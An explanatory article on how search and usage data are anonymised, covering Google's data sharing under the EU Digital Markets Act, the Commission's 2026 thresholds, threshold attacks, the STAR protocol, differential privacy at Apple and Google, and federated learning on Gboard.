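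Rare queries are the riskiest to release because they contain most of the secrets. Thirty people will rarely type the same parcel number, accidentally pasted password, or combination of a private person's name and a disease.

Rare queries are also the most useful, as the Cliqz experiment showed. Damien Desfontaines points out in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that a small search engine can answer "capital of switzerland" without Google's data. It needs that data to learn which obscure pages to index, what people mean by an ambiguous query and which results they stayed to read. Wolfgang Oels of the search engine Ecosia says in TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying* that he wants to go from answering two-thirds of queries to answering all of them.

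About 15 percent of the queries Google receives each day are new to it. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* puts Google's traffic at 13.7 to 16 billion searches a day, so at least two billion of them are new. A filter that drops rare queries would remove each of these until enough other people had typed the same words.

### The data set that few competitors wanted

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law of 2022, requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their business to competitors. Article 6(11) requires Google to give other search engines, on fair terms, data on what people search for, see and click, and to anonymise any personal data it shares. Google began offering a data set on 6 March 2024, the day before the obligation took effect.

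Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google included a query in its list if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The query then stayed on the list for five years. Google gave a result's average rank, views and clicks only if at least five signed-in users had viewed it in the same country and on the same type of device. If a country had too few viewers, Google could give figures for the whole European Economic Area instead.

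Google released the data quarterly, with a quarter's delay, so a search was on average four and a half months old when a competitor received it. Each release had about 30 billion rows, but they covered a narrow range of queries. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries. Jerome (2026) estimates in *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility* that Google removed more than 99 percent of distinct queries and 42 percent of all searches. Jerome works for DuckDuckGo, a competitor that wants the data, but the estimate for distinct queries is consistent with the Commission's range.

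Hardly any search engine took up Google's offer of data. Desfontaines says Google's design made the data "all but useless" for improving a search engine, and that a company with Google's expertise could have done much better. Google had an obvious commercial reason not to make the data more useful. But its rule was also the cautious way to comply with a law that requires anonymity, since a query that 30 people have typed word for word rarely reveals anyone's secret.

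### What the European Commission ordered instead

The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted decision C(2026) 5091 (case DMA.100209) on 16 July. The decision specified how Google must prepare the data and imposed no fine. Its main change was to apply the threshold to the words in a query instead of the query's whole text.

Suppose someone searches for "can tortoises eat courgette flowers". Google first deletes the account name, the IP address, the exact time and other details that could connect this search to the person's other searches. Desfontaines considers this the most important step because it prevents anyone from compiling the kind of search history that exposed AOL's users.

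Software then splits the query into words, and a detector looks for full names, addresses, phone numbers and bank details. Google keeps the record only if at least 50 different users searched for each of these items in the past year. "Tortoises" and "courgette" should pass easily, but a parcel number would not. Google also drops queries longer than 95 percent of those in the same language, mainly to catch private documents pasted by accident. In English the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.

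Next, Google replaces the location with a region of 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants and the phone model with "mobile". At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language. If fewer do, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it drops the record. The Commission says 95 percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

Finally, Google reconnects up to three successive queries if the user was refining a search, for example by clicking "Did you mean" or adding words to the previous query. The last query usually contains everything in the earlier ones, so connecting them reveals little more about the user. But it shows competitors how people improve a vague search.

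| | Google's data set of 2024 | The Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rare queries | Dropped unless 30 signed-in users typed the same text | Dropped if unusually long, or if fewer than 50 users searched for one of the words or names |
| Location | Country | Region, or country if too few users match |
| Behaviour | Views and clicks | Also time spent, in broad intervals, and short chains of refined queries |
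| Delay | About four and a half months on average | At least seven days |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |

The new rules keep far more of the rare queries, which leaves more risk in the data. Desfontaines, who helped design them as a paid adviser to the Commission, set three conditions for an acceptable remaining risk. An attacker must not have a significant chance of finding a specific person's searches, or of identifying the person behind a randomly chosen search. Simple methods must also not be enough to identify many users. These conditions allow a few identifiable records.

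Contracts and audits have to address the privacy risk that remains. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of activity there or more than €50 million in investment. AI chatbots that search the web qualify too. The recipient has to keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete them after 13 months and use them only to improve its search service. It may not train general-purpose AI models on them, pass them on, combine them with other data or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks the arrangements before any data arrive, again within six months, and then every year.

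The Commission wants to protect only the person who searched. If Alice looks up Bob, the data must not reveal that it was Alice, but they may still contain Bob's name. The GDPR therefore still applies to the supposedly anonymous data, which are Bob's personal data. This is a reasonable way to keep searches for footballers and dentists, but it may not reassure people whose names appear in the data.

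### The case against the order

Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 29 September 2026. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google executive Nick Fox as saying that people ask a search engine things they would not ask their spouse or doctor. Google argues that users never agreed to share these questions with other companies, and that each extra copy gives hackers another target. Contractual penalties can't undo a leak, so Google is right to treat contracts as weaker protection than removing the data.

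Google's most striking evidence came from its red team, employees who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii said the team had applied the Commission's draft method to search data and then re-identified users in less than two hours. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* objected that Google had published neither the results nor the method, so outsiders could not check the claim. Desfontaines adds that Google ignored the contracts, used more resources than a recipient realistically would, and mostly did not verify that it had found the right people.

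Desfontaines is hardly neutral, although he once led a team at Google that advised on anonymisation. But he acknowledges that some of Google's experiments exposed unacceptable risks and led the Commission to change the rules. It removed sponsored results, enlarged the regions and raised the minimum group size. This suggests that the red team found real weaknesses, at least in the draft. The final rules would be easier to judge if Google repeated the test on them and published the method.

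The two sides also disagree about what a test should measure. The Commission's team asked how often an attack on a chosen person or record would succeed, while Google looked for the worst cases. Google's approach has some merit at this scale. If the data grew by a billion searches a day and only one in a million revealed its user, that would still be 1,000 revealing searches a day. An employee of a company that received the data could look through it for scandal without choosing a victim in advance.

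Critics outside Google raised similar objections to the draft. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik described it as a daily feed of essentially all searches in Europe, with timestamps, device identifiers and scrolling behaviour. Josep Pujol, head of search at Brave, told TechRadar that nobody should share the data in that form. He objected even though Brave competes with Google and could have benefited.

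The final rules address much of this criticism. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, the Commission dropped the timestamps, device identifiers and exact screen measurements, and raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000. It also added the separate computing environment, which makes it harder to match the searches with other records.

The European Data Protection Board was more measured about the draft in comments that its chair, Anu Talus (2026), sent to the Commission on 5 May. The Board welcomed several of the technical steps and accepted that contracts could reduce the remaining risk, because a binding EU decision would impose them. But it wanted the text to say clearly that changes to the data must provide much of the protection, since contracts alone could not make the risk insignificant. The final decision gives the technical measures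 a "prominent role". The Board also warned that including chatbots could create new ways to identify people, and that the same method might not be sufficient elsewhere. It stressed that it was commenting on selected points, not endorsing the whole plan, so neither side can fairly claim its support.

The Commission expects sharing to begin in January 2027. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google has asked the court to suspend the order while it considers the appeal.

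### The case for sharing more

Competitors have good reasons to want more than the Commission ordered. DuckDuckGo had proposed a similar method in February, with a lower threshold. It would drop any query containing a word that occurred fewer than ten times in the reference data. In a test on DuckDuckGo's English searches, this rule, together with a filter for known identifiers and minimum group sizes for location, removed 7.25 percent of searches. Jerome estimates that the figure would fall to about 2 percent at Google's volume, because more words would meet the threshold.

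DuckDuckGo says its method caught every problematic query in a hand-checked sample. This is encouraging, but such a sample can easily miss the one-in-a-million cases that worry Google. The Commission's version is clearly stricter, since its length limit alone removes about one query in twenty.

The word threshold also drops misspellings, which a search engine needs in order to learn corrections. A test in English may not show how the threshold affects other languages. German and Finnish, for example, join words into long compounds, so more of their harmless queries probably contain a word that fewer than 50 people have searched for. Small languages have fewer users to reach any threshold, yet they are where a small search engine is most likely to need help. The competitors also don't get full search sessions, which Google can study.

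The audits are another burden. Google offers applicants 1,000 rows of data free and an artificial data set for a fee, but they must pass an audit before they can buy even a 5 percent sample of the real data. A small company therefore has to spend a lot of money before it can tell whether the data are worth having. Wolters Kluwer warns that the required investment could exclude technically excellent newcomers with little capital. It adds that Google may charge little more than its costs, so it has a strong incentive to delay.

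Without audits, though, nobody would know whether recipients kept their promises. Even a good auditor can't always tell. Access logs record that an employee opened a batch of searches, but not whether she recognised her neighbour in one of them.

### How the American order differs

In September 2025, the American judge Amit Mehta imposed a similar remedy after finding that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. He ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and data about users' interactions. The remedy runs for six years and excludes advertising data, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*.

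The American definition of the data expressly includes "tail" (rare) queries, so a threshold that removed nearly all of them would be hard to defend. The European Commission set its thresholds in the decision, but the American remedy left the privacy safeguards to a technical committee. In February 2026, Jerome described a six-month effort by the committee to recommend them. Leaving the safeguards to a committee gives experts more freedom to adapt the method, while the European approach gives outsiders exact numbers to criticise.

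Brookings' *Privacy protections in the Google search case* examined the privacy terms in the US Department of Justice's proposed remedies. Google would have had to tell recipients which anonymisation techniques it had used, and the department would have had to confirm that the safeguards worked before Google released any data. Brookings objected that the proposal did not ban recipients from trying to re-identify people, and that regular audits would achieve little without stronger rules to enforce. The Commission's contracts do ban attempts at re-identification.

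Google filed notice of an appeal in January 2026 and asked the court to pause the data sharing. Mulholland (2026) argues in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that the sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk.

### How secrets can pass a threshold

Neither Google's threshold nor the Commission's provides a formal guarantee, because each restricts what data can be released but doesn't limit what an attacker can work out by combining that data with other knowledge. The simplest problem is that a popular query can be about a private person. If a teacher is arrested in a small town, 30 neighbours may well search for the teacher's name. The query could then be released under the threshold, which would spread the rumour about the teacher even though the neighbours' identities were protected.

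Word thresholds also miss unique queries made of common words. "Can a deaf vicar adopt a second child" contains no rare word, but in some regions it may describe only one person. Wolters Kluwer notes that the final rules still allow such combinations. A group of 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language offers little protection, because the text of the query narrows the group further.

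Comparing releases can also reveal what each one leaves out. Suppose a company publishes a query's total for Europe and its count in each country where at least 30 users made it. The total is 100, and the published country counts add up to 99. The remaining search must have come from a country below the threshold. If Luxembourg is the only country left out, a reader can tell that one person there made the search.

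The same can happen over time. If exactly 30 people have made a query and one of them deletes her account, the query disappears from the next release. Someone who knows when she left has reason to suspect she made it. This would rarely be proof, because many people join and leave between releases.

An attacker can also use fake accounts to bring a query just below the threshold. If the threshold is 30 users, an attacker who wants to know whether anyone has searched for "anna lindqvist bankruptcy" can search for it from 29 accounts. If the query appears in the next release, at least one other person has searched for it. This works only for queries the attacker has already guessed.

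A word threshold could make the attack more powerful. If 50 fake users search for a rare surname, the surname becomes a permitted word, and the data may then include other people's queries that contain it, so the attacker no longer has to guess what those people wanted to know. Google's rule that only signed-in users count makes the attack harder, and the Commission requires Google to exclude invalid traffic. The attacker would also need access to the data, which under the European scheme means working for an approved recipient or stealing the data from one.

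Differential privacy addresses these problems by adding random noise to the counts. Desfontaines says the Commission's team did not aim for such a guarantee because it would have made the data much less useful for search. The data probably would have been less useful for rare queries, since noise large enough to conceal one person also obscures a count of one.

### Collecting a query only after enough people have sent it

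Google's thresholds hide rare queries from its competitors, but Google still has the complete log. Brave's search engine has tried to avoid collecting such a log. Users of the Brave browser can opt in to its Web Discovery Project, which grew out of a similar system at Cliqz, to contribute some of their searches and the pages they visit. The browser discards anything that looks private, then sends each remaining item separately so that Brave can't assemble one person's history.

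Filters on the device can still miss a secret. In 2022, researchers at Brave and elsewhere published STAR, a protocol that prevents a server from reading a report until enough people have sent the same one. With a threshold of 30, it works as follows:

1. The browser disguises the query and sends it to a separate randomness server. That server combines it with a secret key and returns a result, which the browser converts into a long number. The randomness server never learns the query, but every browser with the same query obtains the same number.
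2. From this number, the browser calculates an encryption key, a tag and a mathematical curve. It encrypts the query with the key.
3. The browser picks a random point on the curve. Any 30 different points are enough to reconstruct the curve and, from it, the encryption key, but 29 points reveal nothing about the key.
4. The browser sends the encrypted query, the tag and the point to the collecting server through a relay that hides its IP address.
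5. The collecting server groups reports with the same tag. Once a group contains 30 different points, the server reconstructs the key and decrypts the query.

The points work by a method called Shamir secret sharing. With a threshold of three, for example, browsers could hide the number 7 in the curve:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

Three browsers might send the points (1, 10), (2, 15) and (4, 31). Only one quadratic curve passes through all three, and it gives the secret, f(0) = 7. With only two of the points, infinitely many such curves would fit, and f(0) could be any number. The real protocol uses very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which every possible secret remains equally likely when there are too few points.

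The randomness server is necessary because search queries are easy to guess. If a browser could calculate the key from the query alone, the collecting server could do the same for millions of likely queries and see which ones matched. STAR therefore requires that different organisations run the two servers and don't cooperate to read the reports. The randomness server also has to change its secret key regularly and limit how many guesses anyone can test.

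The collecting server can still count the reports that share a tag, even if it can't read them. Fake users are also a problem, since someone who controls 29 browsers and the collecting server can unlock a real person's report by sending the same query from each browser.

STAR also removes harmless rare queries, such as one about tortoises, because the collecting server can't read them to check that they are harmless. Collecting page addresses helps a little, since 40 people may reach the same page about tortoises by typing 40 different questions. This would show that the page is worth indexing, but not which questions it answers.

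## How can a company count what users do without learning what any one of them did?

Differential privacy adds random noise to the counts, which protects users in cases where a frequency threshold fails. Any published result is then almost as likely without a given person's data as with it, so an attacker learns little about that person, no matter what the attacker already knows.

### The definition

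Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except for the data of one person, Alice. A randomised procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results R:

P(result in R, using D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in R, using D′) + δ

The same has to hold with D and D′ swapped, and for anyone in Alice's place. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. If ε and δ are both 0, nobody's data can affect the result, so the result is useless. If ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, then e^ε is 3 and Alice's data can make a result at most three times as likely.

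If an attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Alice uses a certain phrase, the odds are 1 to 99. With ε = ln 3 and no δ, the published result can raise those odds to at most 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. The attacker's estimate could rise to 36 percent with ε = 4 and to 97 percent with ε = 8. Odds also seem to be a good way to explain epsilon to the public. Apple (2024) reported from a workshop that Rachel Cummings and her colleagues compared three kinds of explanation and found those based on odds the most effective.

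Delta (δ) allows a very small chance that the limit set by epsilon fails. A company needs this allowance when it doesn't know in advance what it will find. If Alice is the only person who types a certain phrase, publishing the phrase reveals that somebody typed it, whatever count is published with it.

Like a threshold, the guarantee covers the people who contribute data, and not the people they mention.

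### How privacy losses add up

If Alice sends two reports with privacy budgets of ε₁ and ε₂, her total privacy loss can be as high as ε₁ + ε₂. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives the example of someone who answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times, each time with a 3/4 chance of telling the truth. A single answer reveals little, but if 75 of the 100 answers are "yes", the probability that the truth is "no" is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴.

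The protection a given epsilon provides depends on what it covers. Event-level protection covers a single event, such as typing one emoji. It can hide whether Alice typed a pregnant-woman emoji on Tuesday, but it may not hide that she typed one every day for months. User-level protection covers everything a user contributes, usually within a set period. If Alice contributes 50 events, each with an event-level epsilon of 1, her user-level epsilon could reach 50.

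### Counting one phrase on a million phones

Suppose a keyboard company asks a million phones whether their owners have used a phrase, and 10,000 owners (1 percent) have. The company sets ε at ln 3.

In the local version, each phone adds noise before it sends anything. It flips a virtual coin and sends the true answer if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A phone sends "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 if its owner used the phrase and 1/4 if not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, as the budget requires.

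The company can expect this many yes answers:

10,000 × 3/4 + 990,000 × 1/4 = 255,000

It would expect 250,000 if nobody had used the phrase, and each person who did adds half a "yes" on average. The estimate is therefore:

2 × (yes answers − 250,000) = 10,000

Each answer has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, so the standard error of the estimate is:

2 × √(1,000,000 × 3/16) ≈ 866 people

In 95 percent of surveys, the estimate will fall between about 8,300 and 11,700. That is accurate enough for this phrase, but there is too much noise to detect a phrase that only 500 people used. Measuring a phrase one-tenth as common equally well would require a hundred times as many phones.

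In the central version, the phones send true answers to a trusted server, which adds them up and then adds a single random number to the total. The number comes from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero:

f(x) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b)

Alice's answer changes the true total by at most 1, so it moves the Laplace curve sideways by at most 1. That changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). To keep this factor within e^ε, the server sets b = 1/ε = 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91. The noise then has a standard deviation of √2 × b, or about 1.3 people.

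The central count is about 670 times as accurate as the local one. Central counting can also find phrases that nobody listed in advance. Suppose each person contributes one phrase and the server publishes only those with a noisy count of at least 13. The server then publishes a phrase that only Alice used if the noise is 12 or more. The probability of this, δ, is ½ × e^(−12 ln 3), or just under one in a million. But the server holds everyone's true answers, so a thief or a curious employee might read them.

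Shuffling falls between the two. Each phone adds a little noise and sends its answer through a separate service, which removes names and mixes up the order. The company sees only how many answers were "yes", so other people's random answers help to hide Alice's. In the example, if each phone answered at random with a probability of 1 in 10,000, about 100 phones would do so, and about 50 of them would send a false "yes". The number of false yeses would have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. By my calculation, this variation is enough for a budget of ln 3 with a δ well below one in a million.

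The company's estimate is then off by about 7 people, which is far closer to the error in the central version than to the error in the local one. But if the mixing service reveals who sent what, Alice has almost no protection, because her phone probably sent the truth.

| Version | What reaches the company | Standard error | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A noisy answer from each phone | 866 people | Nobody, if the phone's software works as described |
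| Shuffled | Nearly true answers, unnamed and in random order | About 7 people | The mixing service |
| Central | True answers | 1.3 people | The company, or the hardware that seals off the answers |

Companies can also divide trust between servers. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes how the company counts how often people take each kind of photo at 1.5 million locations. Two server components each add noise, so users don't have to trust either one in particular.

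### The first large systems: RAPPOR and Apple in 2017

Google used RAPPOR in its Chrome browser to find out which homepages people had, because malicious software often changes this setting. Only users who had agreed to send usage statistics took part. It used the local version, with an extra step to protect people who report repeatedly:

1. The browser converts the homepage address into a row of 128 bits. Two mathematical functions choose which bits to set to 1, and the rest stay at 0.
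2. It replaces each bit with a random one with probability 3/4, then saves this noisy row and reuses it for as long as the homepage stays the same.
3. For each report, it adds fresh noise to the saved row, so that the row can't serve as a tracking code.
4. Google adds up the reports, corrects for the known amount of noise and works out which addresses from a list of candidates best explain the totals.

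Each report had a privacy budget of 0.53. Someone who collected a user's reports forever could learn at most the saved row, which is itself noisy. With Chrome's settings, Erlingsson and colleagues' formula gives a total privacy loss of about 2 for a homepage that never changes. The protection weakens if the answer keeps changing predictably, as it would if the browser reported the user's age in days.

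About 14 million people took part. A homepage needed about 14,000 users before Google could detect it, so RAPPOR was good at finding widespread hijacking but could not find an attack on a few thousand people. Google found 31 unexpected homepages this way. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the 8,616 candidate addresses stood out from the noise, but these accounted for about 85 percent of users' homepages.

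Apple's *Learning with privacy at scale* (2017) describes a system that also adds noise on the device and requires users to opt in. When someone types an emoji, the phone picks one of 65,536 functions at random and uses it to convert the emoji into a position in a row of 1,024 bits. It sets that bit to 1 and then flips each bit with probability 1 / (e^(ε/2) + 1). Apple's privacy budget is ε = 4 per emoji, which makes this probability about 12 percent, so the noisy row typically contains more than 100 false 1s. Once a day the phone sends a random selection of its noisy records. Apple's server discards IP addresses, shuffles the records, estimates the totals and passes on only the totals above a threshold.

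Finding new words is harder because the server has no list of words to check. When someone types "Despacito", the phone sends a noisy version of the whole word. It also takes a fragment, such as "sp", joins it to a short code calculated from the whole word, and sends a noisy version of the result. The server finds the popular fragments, joins those with matching codes into candidate words, and then estimates how many people typed each one.

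Apple learned slang such as "bruh" and names in the news such as "Mayweather". It also found many words missing their last letter, such as "lov" and "kno", because people were accidentally hitting the suggestion bar above the keyboard, which inserted a space too early. Apple found this design fault without reading anyone's messages, but only because many people made the same mistake. With the same budget of 4, it also identified websites that used too much energy or memory in its Safari browser.

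### How Apple counts popular Genmoji prompts

Genmoji are custom emoji that an AI model draws from a description, such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple wants to know which descriptions are popular so that it can test new models on typical requests. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that Apple polls random devices whose owners share analytics, asking whether a certain fragment of a prompt has appeared on them. A device may send the true answer, a different fragment chosen at random, or a reply that nothing matched. Apple receives no IP address or account identifier with the answer.

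Apple says it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it. It does not publish the epsilon, so outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is. In the calculation for a million phones, ε = ln 3 gives an error of 866, which would hide a term that only a few hundred people used. With ε = 4, each phone would send its true answer 98 percent of the time and the error would be about 138, so Apple could find such a term. Apple may therefore use a fairly large epsilon, but it might also poll fewer phones about each fragment or rely on shuffling.

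The method finds common prompts and misses unique ones, as Apple intends. It doesn't work for whole emails because hardly any two people write the same one, so Apple compares users' emails with artificial ones instead.

### How Google summarises private recordings

Simple counts can't show what people talk about in long recordings, because somebody first has to sort the recordings by subject. Google has a language model do this for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a central version of differential privacy in which Google does not get to see the true data:

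1. If the user has turned on "Improve for everyone", the phone may select a transcript. It checks which programs may process the transcript, encrypts it and uploads it.
2. A trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor, decrypts the transcript. Outsiders can check the code that runs there.
3. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, answers a question about the transcript, such as what it is about or whether the user is frustrated. The software resets the model after each upload.
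4. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the answers and adds noise.
5. Google receives the noisy totals, without categories that are too small.

*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) gives the example of someone who records a note about an insurance claim, including a policy number and an email address. The model labels the note a "reminder", and only the total number of reminders leaves the sealed environment. If only one person records an encounter with aliens, that category doesn't appear in the results.

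Google's analysts can change the question without weakening the privacy guarantee. Even if they asked whether a recording belonged to Alice, the noise would hide a single "yes". The system also limits how often it can use each upload, which stops analysts from repeating a question to average out the noise.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution the system allows. The system sets this limit using a random sample of the uploads, and that step also needs noise. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who mixes Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that each fall into one category and 17 that each fall into two. If the system set the limit at exactly the 83rd percentile, the limit would equal the number of categories in Alice's upload.

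*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives a user-level privacy budget of 1 for a chart of Recorder topics. Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload separately, so the guarantee to users depends on scheduling uploads so that nobody contributes more than once per period. With a budget of 1 and one topic per recording, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. Tandon puts a batch at up to about 100,000 recordings, and a topic with a few dozen of them could show up above that noise, far fewer than the local systems would need.

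The model may put recordings in the wrong category, which is probably a larger source of error here than noise. Nobody at Google can read a few transcripts to check. The same system can use a model to rate the accuracy of Recorder's summaries, but that model can be wrong too.

Chatbot companies have a similar problem, but their topics are harder to list in advance. Clio, which Anthropic has used on Claude conversations, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without private details and then groups the summaries. Its privacy depends on the model leaving those details out. *Urania* (2025) proposes a method whose privacy guarantee holds even if the model includes them. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the method adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it picks keywords for each group.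 A language model then writes the summaries.

| System | Published budget | What it could find | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPPOR in Chrome | 0.53 per report, about 2 in total for an unchanging homepage | Homepages with more than about 14,000 users | Rarer homepages |
| Apple, 2017 | 4 per event for emoji and for demanding websites | Popular emoji, new slang, demanding websites | Rare words |
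| Genmoji prompts | None | Terms that hundreds of people use | Unique prompts and long texts |
| Google's Recorder summaries | 1 per user | Common topics | Topics with only a handful of recordings |

### Are the budgets too generous?

Apple announced its use of differential privacy in 2016 without publishing its privacy budgets, so researchers reverse-engineered the software to find them. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found a modest budget of 1 or 2 for each record. But the settings allowed a total privacy loss of 16 a day across four uses. Some of these features were not yet active on every device, so the actual maximum was 6 a day on the Mac and 14 on the iPhone versions they examined. Unused allowance carried over from day to day, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 emoji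 records within two days.

A loss of 16 means a result could be almost nine million times as likely with one person's data as without it, which is hardly a limit. Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using the method, but asked it to publish its budgets and let users adjust them.

Apple published some of the budgets in an article later that year, without mentioning these critics. It argued that the budgets were in line with published research and that its server kept no link between one person's records. The first argument is reasonable for a single record but doesn't address the complaint about the total. The second does if users trust Apple to discard the links, but the local version is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

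Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, tested what could happen if someone did link the records. They simulated 150,000 people who each sent one emoji report a day with Apple's privacy budget of 4, and tried to guess which of six skin tones each person preferred. Their attack was right 29 percent of the time after a week and 64 percent after 180 days, compared with 17 percent for random guessing. After 90 days, the 5 percent of guesses with the highest confidence were all correct.

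The attack worked much less well without good estimates of how popular each emoji was, reaching only 31 percent after 180 days. The first week's seven reports have a combined budget of 28, which in theory permits near certainty, yet the attacker was usually wrong. The sum of the budgets describes the worst case and can greatly overstate the practical risk. But the risk grows as reports accumulate, and a lifetime limit on reports would be a better safeguard than an allowance that renews forever.

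Gadotti and colleagues add that if Apple really removes all links, it could collect the original data without identifiers and would hardly need the noise. The argument is fair for emoji, since a thumbs-up from an unknown phone identifies nobody, but less convincing for new words, which may include an unusual surname or a password.

Apple's privacy budgets are still hard to determine. Gadotti and colleagues used a budget of 8 for websites, while a version of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives 4 for learning where people want videos to play automatically, with up to two reports a day. Apple gives no figure for Genmoji. Google does much better with Recorder, publishing both the budget and the code, although Recorder's privacy guarantee depends on hardware with known weaknesses. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) introduced a newer Google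 system that adds cryptography to the trusted hardware.

### Small groups lose the most

Noise affects small groups more than large ones. Suppose a speech service has 5,000 users who speak a certain dialect, and an update breaks it for 1 percent of them. With the local version and ε = ln 3, the standard error is 0.866 × √5,000, or about 61 people, so the company couldn't distinguish the 50 affected users from noise. Among a million users, it would easily notice a fault that affected the same share.

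The company could raise epsilon for the small group, but this would give the weakest protection to the people who are easiest to identify. It could also collect reports for longer, but this would use up more of each person's privacy budget. The central version works better, because an error of 1.3 people leaves the group of 50 clearly visible. Much of the loss of small groups therefore comes from adding noise on every phone, and a company can avoid that loss if it has a server that users can trust.

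### What counts can tell an engineer

Google, like Apple, uses counts to find new words for its keyboard, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes. Counts can also show which requests are popular, so that engineers can test a new model on them.

Counts can also measure failure rates if the device can recognise a failure, for example when someone cancels a request or immediately repeats it. Suppose the failure rate for alarms rises from 2 to 2.3 percent after an update. Even with the local version, the company could use reports from a million phones before the update and another million after it to measure the change with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, so a rise of 0.3 points would be good reason to investigate.

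The company would not know what to fix, though. A phone can report that its owner repeated a request, but not that the recogniser transcribed "Okafor" as "oak afar", because the phone has no correct transcript to compare against. A language model in a sealed environment could label some failures "misheard name", which would narrow the search, but engineers still couldn't listen to the audio to tell whether the cause was an accent, a passing lorry or a faulty microphone.

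The definition of differential privacy rules out showing engineers an individual recording. Suppose a result would reveal what went wrong in Alice's request. Without her data, the probability of that result is 0. With her data, the inequality limits the probability to e^ε × 0 + δ = δ, or perhaps one in a million. Increasing epsilon doesn't help, because e^ε is multiplied by zero. To diagnose the fault, an engineer has to reproduce it or ask Alice for the recording.

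## How can a model learn from data that the company cannot read?

A count can show that many people type "running late", but a phone keyboard also has to learn when to suggest it. That depends on the preceding words, and there are far too many combinations to count each one. A language model can learn which words tend to follow others from examples of real typing. Federated learning lets a company train such a model on data from many devices without being able to read it.

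Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) described how Google used federated learning to improve the keyboard's search suggestions. It also noted that a next-word model trained on phones had performed better than one trained on data collected on Google's servers. Google took several more years to give a formal guarantee of privacy.

### One round on a phone keyboard

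Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google trained more than twenty keyboard models. The models have between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters, which makes them small enough to train on a phone. Training takes from a few hundred to a few thousand rounds, and each round has six steps:

1. **Selecting devices.** Phones contact the server when they are charging and on an unmetered connection. The server sends the current model to a group of them and waits for at least 6,500 replies.
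2. **Training locally.** Each phone runs the model on text its owner has typed and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts that text better. It then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. The result, called an update, is a list of several million small changes.
3. **Limiting the update.** If the overall size of the update exceeds a limit C, the phone shrinks it to C. For British English, C was 5.
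4. **Adding up.** The server adds the updates together.
5. **Adding noise.** The server adds random noise to the sum. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of z × C, and Google set z at 7, so for British English this was 35.
6. **Sending out the new model.** The server divides the noisy sum by the number of phones, applies the result to the model and sends the model to the next group.

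The limit in step 3 applies to everything a phone contributes in that round, so someone who types all day has no more influence than C allows. Noise of 35 on every parameter easily hides an update whose total size is at most 5, but changes that thousands of phones have in common add up and remain visible.

Larger groups can therefore tolerate more noise. Xu and colleagues compared groups of 500 phones and a z of 0.54 with groups of 6,500 phones and a z of 7. The second setting had thirteen times as many phones and as much noise, and its models were about as good or slightly better.

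### What an update gives away

The text stays on the phone, but the update depends on that text and can reveal parts of it. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) uses the next-word model from the Gboard app to show how to recover typed words from a single phone's update.

The model gives each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the scores of words that the owner typed and lowers the others. At each point in the text, the push on a word's score is:

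1 − (the word's predicted probability), if the owner typed it next

0 − (the word's predicted probability), if the owner typed something else

Suppose the model gave both "private" and "purple" a probability of 0.5 percent, and the owner typed "private". Training then pushes the score for "private" up with a strength of 0.995 and the score for "purple" down with a strength of 0.005. Anyone who has copies of the model from before and after training can see which scores went up. When Suliman and Leith trained the model on "learning online is not so private", exactly those six words stood out.

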